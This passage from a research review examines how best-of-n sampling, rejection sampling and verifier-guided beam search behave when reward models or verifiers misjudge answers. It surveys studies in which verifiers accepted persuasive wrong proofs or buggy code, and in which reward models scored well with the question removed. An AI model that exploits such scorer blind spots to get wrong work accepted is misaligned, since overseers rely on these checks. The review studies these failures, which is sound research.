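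Huang and colleagues call C a coverage coefficient, but it differs from the coverage discussed earlier, which is the share of problems with at least one correct sample. If a fifth of the generator's answers are correct and the comparator is the same generator restricted to correct answers, C = 5.

Up to a constant factor, and once n is large enough relative to C, the shortfall in true quality is at most:

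R_max · C · log(R_max/ε)/n + √n · ε

R_max is the highest possible quality. The first term shrinks as n grows, because more draws make it more likely that the candidates include a good answer. The second term grows, because best-of-n can make an answer up to n times as likely as it was under the generator, including one that the scorer badly overrates. Huang and colleagues prove that this second loss is unavoidable in the worst case by constructing problems on which best-of-n loses about that much.

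The two terms balance when n is of order ε^(−2/3), which leaves a shortfall of order ε^(2/3). The best possible method could reduce the shortfall to order ε. If we ignore constants and the coverage coefficient, a scoring error of 0.001 would mean a shortfall of 0.01 for best-of-n and 0.001 for the best possible method. Huang and colleagues conclude that best-of-n is not optimal in general, even with the best choice of n.

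Best-of-n does better on questions whose answers are either right or wrong. If the comparator is the generator restricted to correct answers, it raises the probability of every correct answer by the same factor. Best-of-n is then close to optimal at a well-chosen n, although too large an n can still lower the quality of the answer.

These are worst-case results, and Gao measured a much slower decline. Between n = 1,000 and n = 60,000, the term √n · ε grows almost eightfold, while the KL divergence grows by a factor of 1.7.

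### Accuracy on grade-school mathematics

Huang and colleagues tested best-of-n on GSM8K, grade-school math word problems with known answers, so they could measure correctness directly, without a gold reward model. They generated about 20,000 answers per problem with each of several generators and repeatedly drew subsets to estimate accuracy at different values of n. The table compares accuracy at n = 8,192 with that of a single draw, as a percentage of single-draw accuracy.

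| Generator | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | −12% | +22% | +58% | +64% |
| Llama-3-3B | −4% | +11% | +27% | +30% |
| Phi-3-Mini | −6% | +4% | +12% | +13% |
| Phi-3-Small | −3% | +1% | +6% | +6% |

Only OASST, the smallest of the four reward models, brought accuracy below that of a single draw, and it did so with every generator. OASST also produced the rise and fall mentioned in the first section, so claim (c) was true over the later part of the range. With the other three, accuracy was still higher than that of a single draw after more than 8,000 candidates. It may have peaked at some smaller n, but these gains show that very large n doesn't always make answers worse than no selection.

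One problem that the team examined closely suggests why the scorers differed. On that problem, ArmoRM gave its highest score to a correct answer, and every wrong answer scored lower. Adding candidates can then only help in the long run because, as noted earlier, the top of the score range determines accuracy at large n.

The same scorer can do better on another test. On harder competition problems from the MATH dataset, selecting outputs with OASST cut Mistral-7B's accuracy by 20% but made no clear difference for Phi-3-Mini.

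### Measuring success by win rate

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favourable conclusion about best-of-n. They measure success by win rate, the probability that the selected answer is truly better than a fresh draw from the generator, with ties counting as half. They also use a different measure of the scorer's error, ε, which is how often the scorer's ranking of two random answers differs from their ranking by true quality. If only one of the rankings is a tie, the difference counts as half.

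This suits best-of-n because only the order of the scores affects which answer it picks. Multiplying every score by ten leaves the choice unchanged but can greatly increase the squared error that Huang and colleagues use.

Up to a constant, the shortfall in win rate is at most n · ε · log(1/ε), plus a term for the part of the comparator's behaviour that about n samples cannot reproduce. Sriraman and Block prove that no other method of choosing among samples can guarantee a much smaller shortfall. With a well-chosen n, best-of-n is therefore optimal up to a logarithmic factor. But the first term grows with n, so choosing from too many samples can still reduce true quality.

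The two papers disagree about whether the weakness Huang and colleagues found matters in practice. Sriraman and Block call it an artifact of the assumptions. The harmful cases in the earlier proof involve rare answers of very high quality, which best-of-n fails to find or recognise. Missing such an answer can lower average quality a lot but win rate very little, because a win counts the same however much better the winning answer is. Sriraman and Block also show that a small pairwise error does not guarantee a small loss of average quality, so their result does not replace the earlier one.

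The disagreement disappears when answers are either right or wrong, because average quality and win rate then amount to the same measure. In that case, both papers find that best-of-n does well at the right n and can do badly when n is larger. Huang and colleagues expect a difference to return under finer grading, such as judging the whole proof as well as the final answer.

Neither kind of average error is enough to identify which scorers are safe at large n. The previous section's comparison of four scorers showed this for pairwise accuracy. The bounds allow for this by covering the worst case, in which the scorer's mistakes fall where they do the most damage.

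A high win rate also doesn't show that answers are true unless the comparison favours true answers. Sriraman and Block note that in practice human labellers or a strong language model usually decide which answer wins. If those judges prefer a convincing falsehood to a correct answer, the falsehood counts as a win.

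## Do verifiers let convincing wrong solutions through when answers can be checked?

In mathematics and code, an answer key or a fuller set of tests can show which of the selected solutions are wrong. In experiments in both fields, verifiers accepted some wrong solutions, and these errors mattered most on hard problems, where correct solutions are rare.

A verifier may accept a wrong solution because it never examined the faulty part, as when a test suite never runs a program on an empty list. The error is persuasive only if the verifier examined that part and judged it sound.

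### The ceiling on resampling

In rejection sampling, a system draws solutions one at a time and returns the first one that the verifier accepts. Google's mathematics agent Aletheia works roughly this way. According to *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems*, it keeps generating solutions until its own verifier accepts one or it reaches a limit on model calls.

Three rates determine how often the returned solution is correct:

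- p is the generator's accuracy on a single draw.
- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.

On any one draw, the chance of getting a correct solution that passes is p·TPR, and the chance of getting a wrong one that passes is (1 − p)·FPR. The accuracy of the returned solution is therefore:

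accuracy = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR)

The table applies this formula to a verifier that accepts 95% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones.

| Generator's accuracy (p) | Correct solutions accepted per 1,000 draws | Wrong solutions accepted per 1,000 draws | Accuracy of the returned solution | Average draws needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 285 | 70 | 80% | 2.8 |
| 10% | 95 | 90 | 51% | 5.4 |
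| 2% | 19 | 98 | 16% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | about 5 | about 100 | 5% | 9.6 |

The formula does not include the number of draws, so a solution accepted on the 500th attempt at a problem is no more likely to be right than one accepted on the first. More attempts therefore cannot raise the accuracy ceiling. Best-of-n with a pass/fail verifier has the same ceiling, because it chooses at random among the solutions that pass.

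On hard problems, the ceiling depends mostly on the false positive rate. When p is 2%, accepting every correct solution would raise accuracy only from 16% to 17%. Reaching 90% would require accepting no more than about one wrong solution in 460.

### Unit tests and the bugs they miss

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this ceiling for code in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. Their verifier was the set of unit tests that comes with HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming tasks. They ran the accepted programs on HumanEval+, which adds many more tests, and counted a program as correct if it passed them all. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per task. They repeated the comparison on a second benchmark, MBPP, with 50 programs per task.

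Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models failed the fuller tests more often. For some models, a program that passed the original tests was less likely to be correct than a single unchecked program from GPT-4o. These models cannot match GPT-4o by resampling, however many programs they generate.

Low model accuracy alone produces this pattern. If a verifier accepts every correct program and 10% of wrong ones, 98% of the programs it accepts are correct when the model gets 80% of its programs right, but only 81% are when the model gets 30% right. The result therefore doesn't show that a weaker model's wrong programs are each more likely to pass, although Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models write more fragile code. Much of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests.

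The team also asked how many attempts are worthwhile if errors are penalised. A correct program earned 1 point, an incorrect program that was accepted lost a set number of points, and a task with no accepted program scored 0. With a 4-point penalty, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models compared, even if computation was free. When the penalty was high enough, it was best not to attempt the tasks at all.

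Extra attempts do harm even though the ceiling on each problem is fixed, because problems differ in difficulty. Systems solve the easy ones within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard ones, where an accepted solution is more likely to be wrong. The table shows this for an invented set of problems, half with p = 30% and half with p = 2%, using the same verifier as before.

| Maximum attempts per problem | Problems answered correctly | Problems answered wrongly | Share of answers that are correct |
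|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 8% | 64% |
| 4 | 36% | 25% | 60% |
| 16 | 47% | 46% | 51% |
| Unlimited | 48% | 52% | 48% |

If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses one, the best limit is four attempts, and allowing unlimited attempts gives a score below zero. Among real models, the share of accepted programs that were wrong rose steeply for Llama-3.1-70B but much more gradually for the Code Llama and Command models. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

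The wrong programs accepted in this study passed because the tests did not cover their errors. Stroebl and colleagues read ten of these programs. One, meant to return the positive numbers in a list, wrongly turned decimals into integers, but the original tests contained only integers. Another failed on an empty list, and a third was too slow on large inputs. A test suite checks only what a program does, so persuasive presentation cannot affect the result. The accepted wrong programs also followed the requested naming and formatting conventions less closely than correct programs did. They do not fit the strict definition of a persuasive falsehood either, because a correct program would also have passed the tests and received the same score.

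Checking only the final answer to a mathematics problem also lets faulty reasoning through. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a reward model to select solutions from up to 256 candidates, then had people read those with correct final answers and mark any with faulty reasoning. On AIME problems, accuracy generally rose with the number of candidates, whether the team counted all correct final answers or only those with sound reasoning. The gap between the two measures remained, so selecting from more candidates improved accuracy without eliminating faulty reasoning behind correct answers.

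The gap was wider on harder benchmarks, and it also affected estimates of how much a better scorer could achieve. When Wang and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any candidate had the correct final answer, coverage looked far higher than best-of-n accuracy. Much of that difference disappeared when they required sound reasoning.

Some of these solutions were hardly persuasive. One gave an answer with no working, and another assumed three values of a function without explaining why. The answer check missed these faults because it covered only the final answer. The reward model also received the reasoning, but it may have scored these solutions highly because their answers were right.

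### How the score ranking sets the ceiling

Many verifiers give a score, so a developer can raise the score required for acceptance. Suppose a stricter threshold lets through 30% of correct solutions and 0.1% of wrong ones. When p is 2%, accuracy rises from 16% to 86%, but each accepted solution takes about 143 draws instead of 8.5. The accuracy ceiling on hard problems therefore depends on the threshold.

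The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the available trade-offs. For each false positive rate F, it gives the highest true positive rate T(F) that any threshold can achieve without exceeding F. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *ROC-n-reroll* that, on a given question, p and this curve fully determine the accuracy of both rejection sampling and best-of-n. For best-of-n with at least two candidates, the formula is:

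accuracy = 1 − (1 − p) · n · ∫ ψ(F)ⁿ⁻¹ dF, for F from 0 to 1

where ψ(F) = (1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − T(F))

Here ψ(F) is the probability that a random solution scores below the threshold that lets through a fraction F of wrong solutions. A wrong solution at that threshold is selected if the other n − 1 candidates all score lower, which has probability ψ(F)ⁿ⁻¹. The integral averages this probability over the possible scores of a wrong solution. Multiplying by n(1 − p) gives the total probability that a wrong solution is selected.

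Different parts of the curve matter at different values of n. Going from one candidate to two changes accuracy by p(1 − p)(2A − 1), where A is the area under the whole curve. This area is also the chance that the scorer ranks a random correct solution above a random wrong one. At very large n, only the start of the curve matters, where the threshold is strictest. If s is the slope there, accuracy approaches:

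p·s / (p·s + 1 − p)

This is the earlier ceiling formula with s in place of TPR/FPR. Rejection sampling approaches the same limit as its threshold rises, because the top-scoring candidate among a very large number has a score that few solutions reach, so picking it is much like setting an extremely strict threshold. With p at 2%, the limit is 16% if s is 9.5 and 95% if s is 1,000.

In the second section's worked example, the curve starts with a slope of zero because all the highest-scoring answers are wrong. Dorner and colleagues show that accuracy can fall as n grows only if the curve is not concave, which means that, somewhere on the scale, a higher score makes a solution less likely to be correct.

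They also prove that the limit of a scorer's accuracy can't be inferred from results at small n. Unless a scorer's accuracy approaches 100%, then for any chosen n there are two other scorers that perform almost identically up to that n, but one then approaches 0% accuracy and the other 100%.

The experiments used language models as verifiers, each grading solutions from 0 to 10. On individual questions from GSM8K, the set of grade-school problems, the formulas closely predicted accuracy. On one question, several verifiers gave nearly the same accuracy up to n = 3, but their accuracies diverged at larger n.

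Dorner and colleagues then tested all of GSM8K and MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, with Qwen3-1.7B writing the solutions. At the same average number of samples, rejection sampling was more accurate than best-of-n when that number was small, but best-of-n caught up as it grew. On GSM8K, Qwen3-32B was no better as a verifier than the smaller Qwen3-4B with few samples, but it was better with more.

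An ROC curve shows how often a verifier misjudges solutions, but not why. An error that was never tested for and a persuasive error affect the curve in the same way if they get the same score.

### Why a larger pool can make checking more accurate

Zhao and colleagues found that verification brought large gains even on problems that the generator rarely solves, where the ceiling suggests it should do poorly. In their main experiments, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 200 solutions per question and checked the promising ones up to 50 times each. For each check, the model rewrote the solution as a theorem with supporting lemmas and proofs, then looked for errors. The system returned the solution that passed the largest share of its checks, using direct comparisons to settle near-ties.

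| Benchmark | Single solution | Most common answer among 200 | Highest-scoring solution among 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (15 questions) | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| MATH (500 questions) | 426 | 460 | 467 |
| LiveBench Math (200 questions) | 104 | 118 | 135 |
| LiveBench Reasoning (140 questions) | 63 | 75 | 97 |

These figures come from a single run on each benchmark. Some of the gain came from higher coverage. To remove that effect, Zhao and colleagues looked only at questions where the pool contained at least one correct solution. On these questions, choosing at random would become less accurate as the pool grew. If each candidate had a 10% chance of being correct, for example, a random choice would be right 53% of the time with 2 candidates and 10% with 50. The verifier's accuracy instead rose with the number of candidates, which Zhao and colleagues call implicit scaling.

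Their explanation is that correct solutions vary in quality. Some skip a step or contain a harmless slip, which makes them hard to tell from wrong ones. A larger pool is more likely to include a rigorous solution that the verifier can confirm with confidence.

However, a larger pool is also more likely to include a polished wrong solution. Accuracy rises only if the top score among correct solutions increases more than the top score among wrong ones, which in Dorner's terms requires the ROC curve to start steeply. The measured rise fits the quality explanation, but any other scorer that gave its highest scores mostly to correct solutions would also produce a rise.

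On one AIME problem, only one of the 200 solutions reached the correct answer, 601. That solution passed 98% of its checks, while the best-scoring wrong one passed 76%. The most common answer, 1, appeared in 124 solutions, none of which passed more than 36%. Choosing from a smaller pool would probably have failed, because a random 50 of these solutions would include the correct one only a quarter of the time.

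A single pass/fail verdict would also have done badly. On a small set of earlier AIME questions, the verifier wrongly rejected 7% of correct solutions and wrongly accepted 7% of incorrect ones. With p at 0.5%, those rates would cap accuracy at about 6%. The system succeeded because its finer scores separated the correct solution from the many wrong ones that might have passed.

Zhao and colleagues left some important questions out of their analysis of implicit scaling. They excluded questions whose most common answer was correct, and those for which 50 draws would probably be all correct or all wrong. The questions likely to get only wrong answers include the hardest ones, where the ceiling is lowest.

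Some errors in these experiments were persuasive. Zhao and colleagues collected difficult cases from their searches and asked other models to judge them. GPT-4o recognised 31% of the wrong solutions as wrong, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 22.5% and o1-preview 69%. One wrong solution to a logic puzzle relied on a statement that was not in the puzzle. The judges were given both the puzzle and the solution, so they had the information needed to find this error.

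The team chose these cases for their difficulty, and the judges are now old. In Guan and Du's 2026 tournaments, described in the first section, Gemini 3.1 Pro's wrong AIME answers never won when a correct one was available.

### Errors from stronger generators

The generator's ability also affects how easy its errors are to catch. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models check one another's solutions to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used problems on which every generator had made at least one error, so both models' errors came from the same set of problems.

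The share of wrong solutions rejected greatly affects the ceiling. If p is 50% and the verifier accepts every correct solution, rejecting 68% of wrong ones gives an accuracy of 76%. Rejecting only 17% gives 55%, hardly better than no verification.

Zhou and colleagues found that weaker models often contradicted themselves or made other obvious errors, while stronger models tended to make a mistake early and then reason consistently from it. A separate LLM judge confirmed that obvious errors became rarer as generators improved. The verifiers saw this reasoning in full and still accepted it, so many of these errors were persuasive. Verifiers may also have accepted some wrong solutions because they misinterpreted the problem in the same way as the generator.

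Stroebl and colleagues seem to report the opposite, but they measured something else. They counted the share of accepted programs that were wrong, which is high for weak models partly because most of their programs are wrong. Zhou and colleagues counted the share of wrong solutions that verifiers accepted. A stronger model can make fewer errors and still have a larger share of them accepted. The type of verifier also matters, because consistent reasoning can lead a language model to accept a wrong solution but has no effect on a unit test.

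Filtering can help weaker generators most. On fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B was 10.3 percentage points less accurate than Gemma2-27B, but the gap fell to 2.5 points after GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions.

Verifiers also rejected more correct solutions as problems became harder, which further limits how much verification can help. Their ability to catch errors showed no clear trend with difficulty. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers often solved the problem themselves and compared answers. In 39% of the wrongly rejected solutions to hard problems, the verifier had made a mistake in its own solution.

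This experiment shows that a language model is more likely to miss errors that have no visible contradictions. It does not directly test claim (b), that the selected errors are more convincing than the same generator's other errors, because it varied the generator.

### Proofs graded by models

Most open problems in mathematics call for a proof of a general statement, as *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) points out, so a program can't settle them by checking an example or a number. A person or a model has to judge the argument, unless someone writes the proof in a language that a formal checker accepts.

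In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5 to judge 48 proofs for two of the hardest problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. A weaker model, GPT-OSS-120B, had written the proofs, and all 48 contained critical errors. GPT-5 accepted seven of them. A system that kept drawing similar proofs until GPT-5 accepted one would return a false proof after about seven attempts on average.

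A majority vote over five judgements did not fix the problem, which suggests that the errors were persuasive to GPT-5 and not just random oversights. Giving GPT-5 a correct solution for comparison did not fix it either. Leading models had nevertheless scored above 90% on a benchmark for judging proofs.

High benchmark scores can come from clues unrelated to the mathematics. Mahdavi and colleagues tested a crude rule on human-graded proofs. It marked a proof wrong if the problem mentioned a triangle, and otherwise marked it right only if the proof contained a line of three hyphens. The rule was correct 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1. It worked because models often failed at geometry, and because the models that wrote the best proofs tended to separate sections with hyphens.

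A trained judge can have a similar weakness. Mahdavi and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model on human grades, and the share of correct proofs among the competition proofs it accepted rose from 23% to 54%. On problems with checkable final answers, the share rose only from 60% to 63%, which is within the normal variation between runs. They suspect that the judge mainly learned to spot poor presentation, such as missing justifications. Such a judge would be vulnerable to a false proof that looked complete.

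Selection still helped on a problem that the generator could occasionally solve. Mahdavi and colleagues generated 256 proofs of another problem from the same competition, narrowed them to 16 in a knockout tournament and judged each remaining proof 32 times. This procedure chose a correct proof half the time, while a simpler method never did. The result is preliminary and covers one problem, but it fits the ceiling formula, under which selection can succeed only if the generator sometimes writes a correct proof.

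*LemmaBench* (2026) reports similar weaknesses on research mathematics. Mathematicians reviewed 44 proofs of research-level lemmas, all of which an LLM judge had accepted. They found 17–33% of the proofs wrong, depending on which model wrote them. The judge also rejected some proofs for imprecision that a mathematician would have accepted.

In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, Sun (2026) tested verification on 21 research-level proofs, 10 of which experts had found invalid. A model that read each proof as a whole caught eight of the 10. The two it accepted contained false mathematical claims, on topics the model did not know well, within rigorous-looking arguments. These are clear examples of persuasive errors, but there are only two.

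Sun then had the model justify every step in writing and support each outside theorem with a proof or a citation. The model rejected all 10 invalid proofs but failed to verify three of the 11 valid ones. This can be a good trade-off for hard problems, because lowering the false positive rate raises the ceiling much more than lowering the true positive rate reduces it.

People still judge subtle errors more consistently than models do. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct olympiad solutions and had two experts grade the 48 results from 0 to 7. The experts' grades were within one point of each other 85% of the time, and they scored 0.76 on a standard measure of agreement, higher than any of the 20 models tested. Because the researchers designed the errors to be subtle, the results do not show how often such errors arise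 in ordinary sampling.

Grading is easier with a correct solution to compare against. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) finds that pass/fail grading with a reference solution does not require a strong model. This helps with marking competition problems, but open problems have no reference solution.

Mathematicians therefore still check what the verifiers accept. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) used Gemini to work through 700 of Paul Erdős's conjectures that a database listed as open. An AI verifier filtered the solutions, and experts then judged the remaining ones for correctness and novelty. After this review, 13 problems remained, five with apparently new solutions and eight with solutions already in the literature. Because this count was taken after the experts' review, it does not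 measure how often the AI verifier was right.

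## What changes when the scorer steers each step of the reasoning?

If a scorer rates solutions while the generator is still writing them, the system can abandon flawed solutions early and use its computation on more promising ones. But it can also abandon a correct solution because of one low score. In experiments, steering each step with a trained scorer usually gives better answers than generating a single solution, but it often does no better than choosing among finished solutions.

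### How verifier-guided search works

In verifier-guided search, a scorer's ratings determine which unfinished solutions the generator continues. Most of the experiments below use beam search, which considers K candidates at each step and keeps b of them (b is the beam width).

1. The generator writes K possible first steps.
2. The scorer rates each candidate.
3. The search keeps the b highest-rated candidates and deletes the rest.
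4. The generator writes K/b possible next steps for each candidate kept, which makes K candidates again.
5. The search repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has b complete solutions.

If the user needs a single answer, the system then picks one of these solutions, usually by score.

Two kinds of scorer are common. An outcome value model estimates how likely an unfinished solution is to reach a correct final answer. A process reward model judges whether each step is correct. A valid line of algebra that doesn't lead towards the answer should therefore score high with a process reward model and low with an outcome value model.

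Training often blurs this distinction, as Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. Human labels for individual steps are expensive, so developers often have a model finish the solution several times from each step. They may then label the step correct if any attempt reaches the right answer. These labels reflect the chance of success, so a wrong step can count as correct if the model later reaches the right answer by luck. Math-Shepherd, a widely used training set, uses this kind of automatic labelling.

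### How one low score loses a correct solution

Suppose a price falls by 20% and then rises by 25%, and the question is how it has changed overall. The table shows three solutions with invented scores. The search keeps two of them at each step. For simplicity, each solution has only one continuation.

| Solution | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | Turns the changes into multipliers, 0.8 and 1.25: scores 0.55 | Multiplies them to get 1: 0.85 | No change: 0.95 |
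| B (wrong) | Writes the changes as −20 and +25: 0.70 | Adds them to get +5: 0.75 | 5% higher: 0.80 |
| C (wrong) | Cuts a price of 100 to 20: 0.60 | Adds 25% to get 25: 0.30 | 75% lower: 0.10 |

After the first step, the search deletes A, which scores 0.05 below C. A's later steps would have scored high, but the generator never writes them. The search finishes B and C and returns B.

Best-of-3 would let the generator finish all three. It would then return A if it ranked them by their last score, or B if it used their lowest score, another common rule. Waiting until the end therefore helps only if the early misjudgement does not affect the final ranking.

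One unlucky score eliminated A, while B, the persuasive falsehood, survived because the scorer overrated it at every step. But once A was gone, the search was bound to return a wrong answer, even if B had been as unconvincing as C.

The risk of losing every correct path compounds with the number of steps, as Joo and Klabjan (2026) show in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*. If a search has a 95% chance of keeping a correct path at each step, the chance that one remains is 60% after 10 steps and 21% after 30. Guided search can still be much better than no guidance, since an unguided generator that gets each step right 80% of the time completes 10 correct steps in only 11% of attempts.

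### What happens as the search grows

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared beam search with repeated sampling, which draws complete solutions independently. Two generators, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, attempted problems from GSM8K and MATH. The scorers were outcome value models trained on the generators' own solutions and process reward models trained on Math-Shepherd. In the main comparison, beam search considered eight next steps for each partial solution it kept and produced up to 32 complete solutions.

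Search was well ahead when each method produced one solution, but repeated sampling overtook it as the number grew. This happened with both generators, both benchmarks and both kinds of scorer. A follow-up, *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models* (2025), gives these figures for Mistral on GSM8K:

| Complete solutions | Repeated sampling | Search with an outcome value model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.9% | 75.4% |
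| 8 | 84.7% | 84.0% |
| 16 | 90.8% | 85.8% |

The percentages measure coverage, so a problem counts as solved if at least one solution is correct, even if the system could not tell which one. A random pick from the 16 repeated samples would be correct only about 53% of the time. Coverage is the right measure when a formal checker can identify a correct proof. Without one, best-of-16 would still have to select the correct solution, so these results do not show that search returns worse answers than best-of-n.

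Coverage also grows faster when attempts are independent. For the generator that gets each of ten steps right 80% of the time, the chance that at least one independent solution is correct rises from 11% with one attempt to 60% with eight and 97% with 32. Solutions from a search often share their early steps, so they tend to fail together. Repeated sampling could therefore overtake search even if the scorer did not particularly favour convincing errors.

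Search's disadvantage was larger on harder problems. The next table shows search's coverage minus repeated sampling's coverage, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath on MATH. Level 5 is the hardest, and "unseen" means the training data contained no problems from that level.

| Scorer | Complete solutions | Level 1 | Level 4 | Level 4, unseen | Level 5 | Level 5, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
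| Outcome value model | 1 | +11.6 | +17.7 | +14.1 | +7.0 | +1.2 |
| Outcome value model | 32 | −3.1 | −19.3 | −25.8 | −23.9 | −32.8 |
| Process reward model | 1 | +8.5 | +13.5 | +8.1 | +2.5 | +5.0 |
| Process reward model | 32 | −11.6 | −43.8 | −46.1 | −37.8 | −39.1 |

Leaving a level out of training increased the loss at 32 solutions with both scorers. But the generator wasn't trained on that level either, so the scorer may not account for the whole difference. Yu and colleagues suspect that noisy labels in Math-Shepherd contributed to the process reward model's poor results.

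To find out where searches failed, the team had the generator complete each unfinished solution 4 times on GSM8K or 16 times on MATH, and called the solution valid if any completion reached the right answer. In 77–89% of failed searches with an outcome value model, the generator had produced at least one valid unfinished solution at the step where the search failed, but the search kept none. In the rest, the generator had failed to produce a valid one.

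In a test of the first step, increasing the number of candidates to as many as 256 made valid paths available on more problems, but the scorers' success at keeping one rose only slightly, levelled off or fell. The errors that ended searches were most common where few candidates were valid.

The difficulty is partly that the scorer has to judge unfinished work. When the team completed each candidate once and ranked it by the same scorer's rating of the completed solution, the search kept a valid path 1.7 to 6 percentage points more often. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) had earlier described a similar method, lookahead search, which generates a few further steps before scoring each candidate and requires more computation.

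### Results with stronger process reward models

Yu and colleagues did not test larger scorers or larger training sets, and process reward models have since improved. Zhang and colleagues trained one only on examples where the automatic labels and an LLM judge agreed on where the errors were. They tested it on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The score, out of 100, balances accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on sound ones.

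| Process reward model | ProcessBench score | Flawed solutions with correct answers: errors located |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, trained on Math-Shepherd | 28.9 | 4% |
| 7 billion parameters, new training data | 73.5 | 54% |
| 72 billion parameters, new training data | 78.3 | 58% |

This improvement did not make search better than best-of-n. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) used the new 7-billion-parameter model to guide a generator of the same size on 23 mathematics benchmarks and measured the accuracy of the returned answer.

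| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 72.7% |
| Beam search, keeping 4 solutions | 71.9% |
| Keeping only the best of 6 next steps | 71.6% |
| Keeping only the best of 20 next steps | 71.2% |
| Most common answer among 8 | 71.4% |
| At least one of 8 solutions correct | 79.8% |

The difference between beam search and best-of-8 was not statistically significant, although the search methods generated considerably more text. Scores near the end of a solution correlated with the correctness of the answer at about 0.5, compared with 0.37 ten steps earlier. The scores were also less reliable on benchmarks outside the scorer's training data. Song, Ma and colleagues (2026) report the same weakness on unfamiliar reasoning in *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning*.

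The unreliability Yu and colleagues diagnosed therefore persists in a stronger scorer. It is less clear whether the large loss of coverage persists, because Cinquin and colleagues kept the beam width at four and measured returned answers. Search may help only when the scorer is very good. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites experiments in which tree search needed a scorer at least 90% accurate to improve on simpler ranking.

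Search looks better when compared with a single draw. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) tested three generators with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions in mathematics, science, medicine and logic. Even with a process reward model trained on Math-Shepherd, keeping four solutions raised accuracy by 3.4 points for Qwen, 6.2 for Llama and 8.9 for Mistral. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) reports that beam search made a 3-billion-parameter model about as accurate as a 32-billion-parameter one on three mathematics datasets.

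### Convincing errors or plain noise?

Random scoring errors can explain why a search loses correct paths. Dalal and colleagues also argue that they can make a wider search harmful. In their model, one candidate is correct, all the others are wrong, and every score contains independent, normally distributed noise. If Δ is the difference in quality between correct and wrong candidates and σ is the standard deviation of the noise, they predict that search stops helping beyond this many candidates:

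n = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²)

At roughly this threshold, the best wrong score is expected to match the correct candidate's score, but selection still beats chance. If Δ is 2.33 times σ, for example, the formula gives 16 candidates, and the scorer would pick the correct one about 70% of the time, compared with 6% for a random choice. The model also assumes only one correct candidate, however large the pool. If the share of correct candidates stays fixed instead, independent noise can't push accuracy below that of a single draw, as explained in the second section.

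A real fall in accuracy below that of a single draw would therefore suggest that the scorer favours certain wrong steps. Dalal and colleagues may have found such a fall when they replaced the process reward model with perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under the model. When they kept the solutions with the lowest perplexity, accuracy fell from 59.7% to 54.3% for Llama and from 42.4% to 38.5% for Mistral, but barely changed for Qwen. The standard errors at the wider setting were 3.4 and 2.7 points, so both declines could be due to chance.

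Stronger evidence of systematic error comes from an experiment in which Yu and colleagues chose paths partly at random. In the most random version, a path that scored 1 was only about 10% more likely to be drawn than one that scored 0. Yet this near-random choice kept at least one valid path more often than taking the eight highest-rated of 64 candidates did. The improvement was 1.6 percentage points on GSM8K, 6.1 on MATH and 11.2 on both sets of unseen problems.

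To produce this result, the scorer must have made related mistakes about groups of candidates. If its errors were independent, the top eight would be at least as likely as a random eight to include a valid path. But if it overrates one wrong idea, eight versions of that idea can fill the beam. Joo and Klabjan designed a search to address this problem, which accepts somewhat lower scores to keep solutions that differ from one another. Their search beat the other methods they tested, including ones that score only finished solutions, in 14 of 16 settings.

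Some known blind spots would favour convincing errors, though a shared mistake need not be convincing. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) found in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* that removing the problem statement barely changed reward models' scores, while altering numbers or disrupting the flow of the reasoning changed them a lot. A coherent solution to a misread question could therefore score well at every step.

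Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) found a similar blind spot in the scorer that Cinquin and colleagues used. In *Reward Under Attack*, they altered questions and solutions and measured how far its score, which runs from 0 to 1, moved on average:

| Change | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Reword the solution | −0.01 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 |
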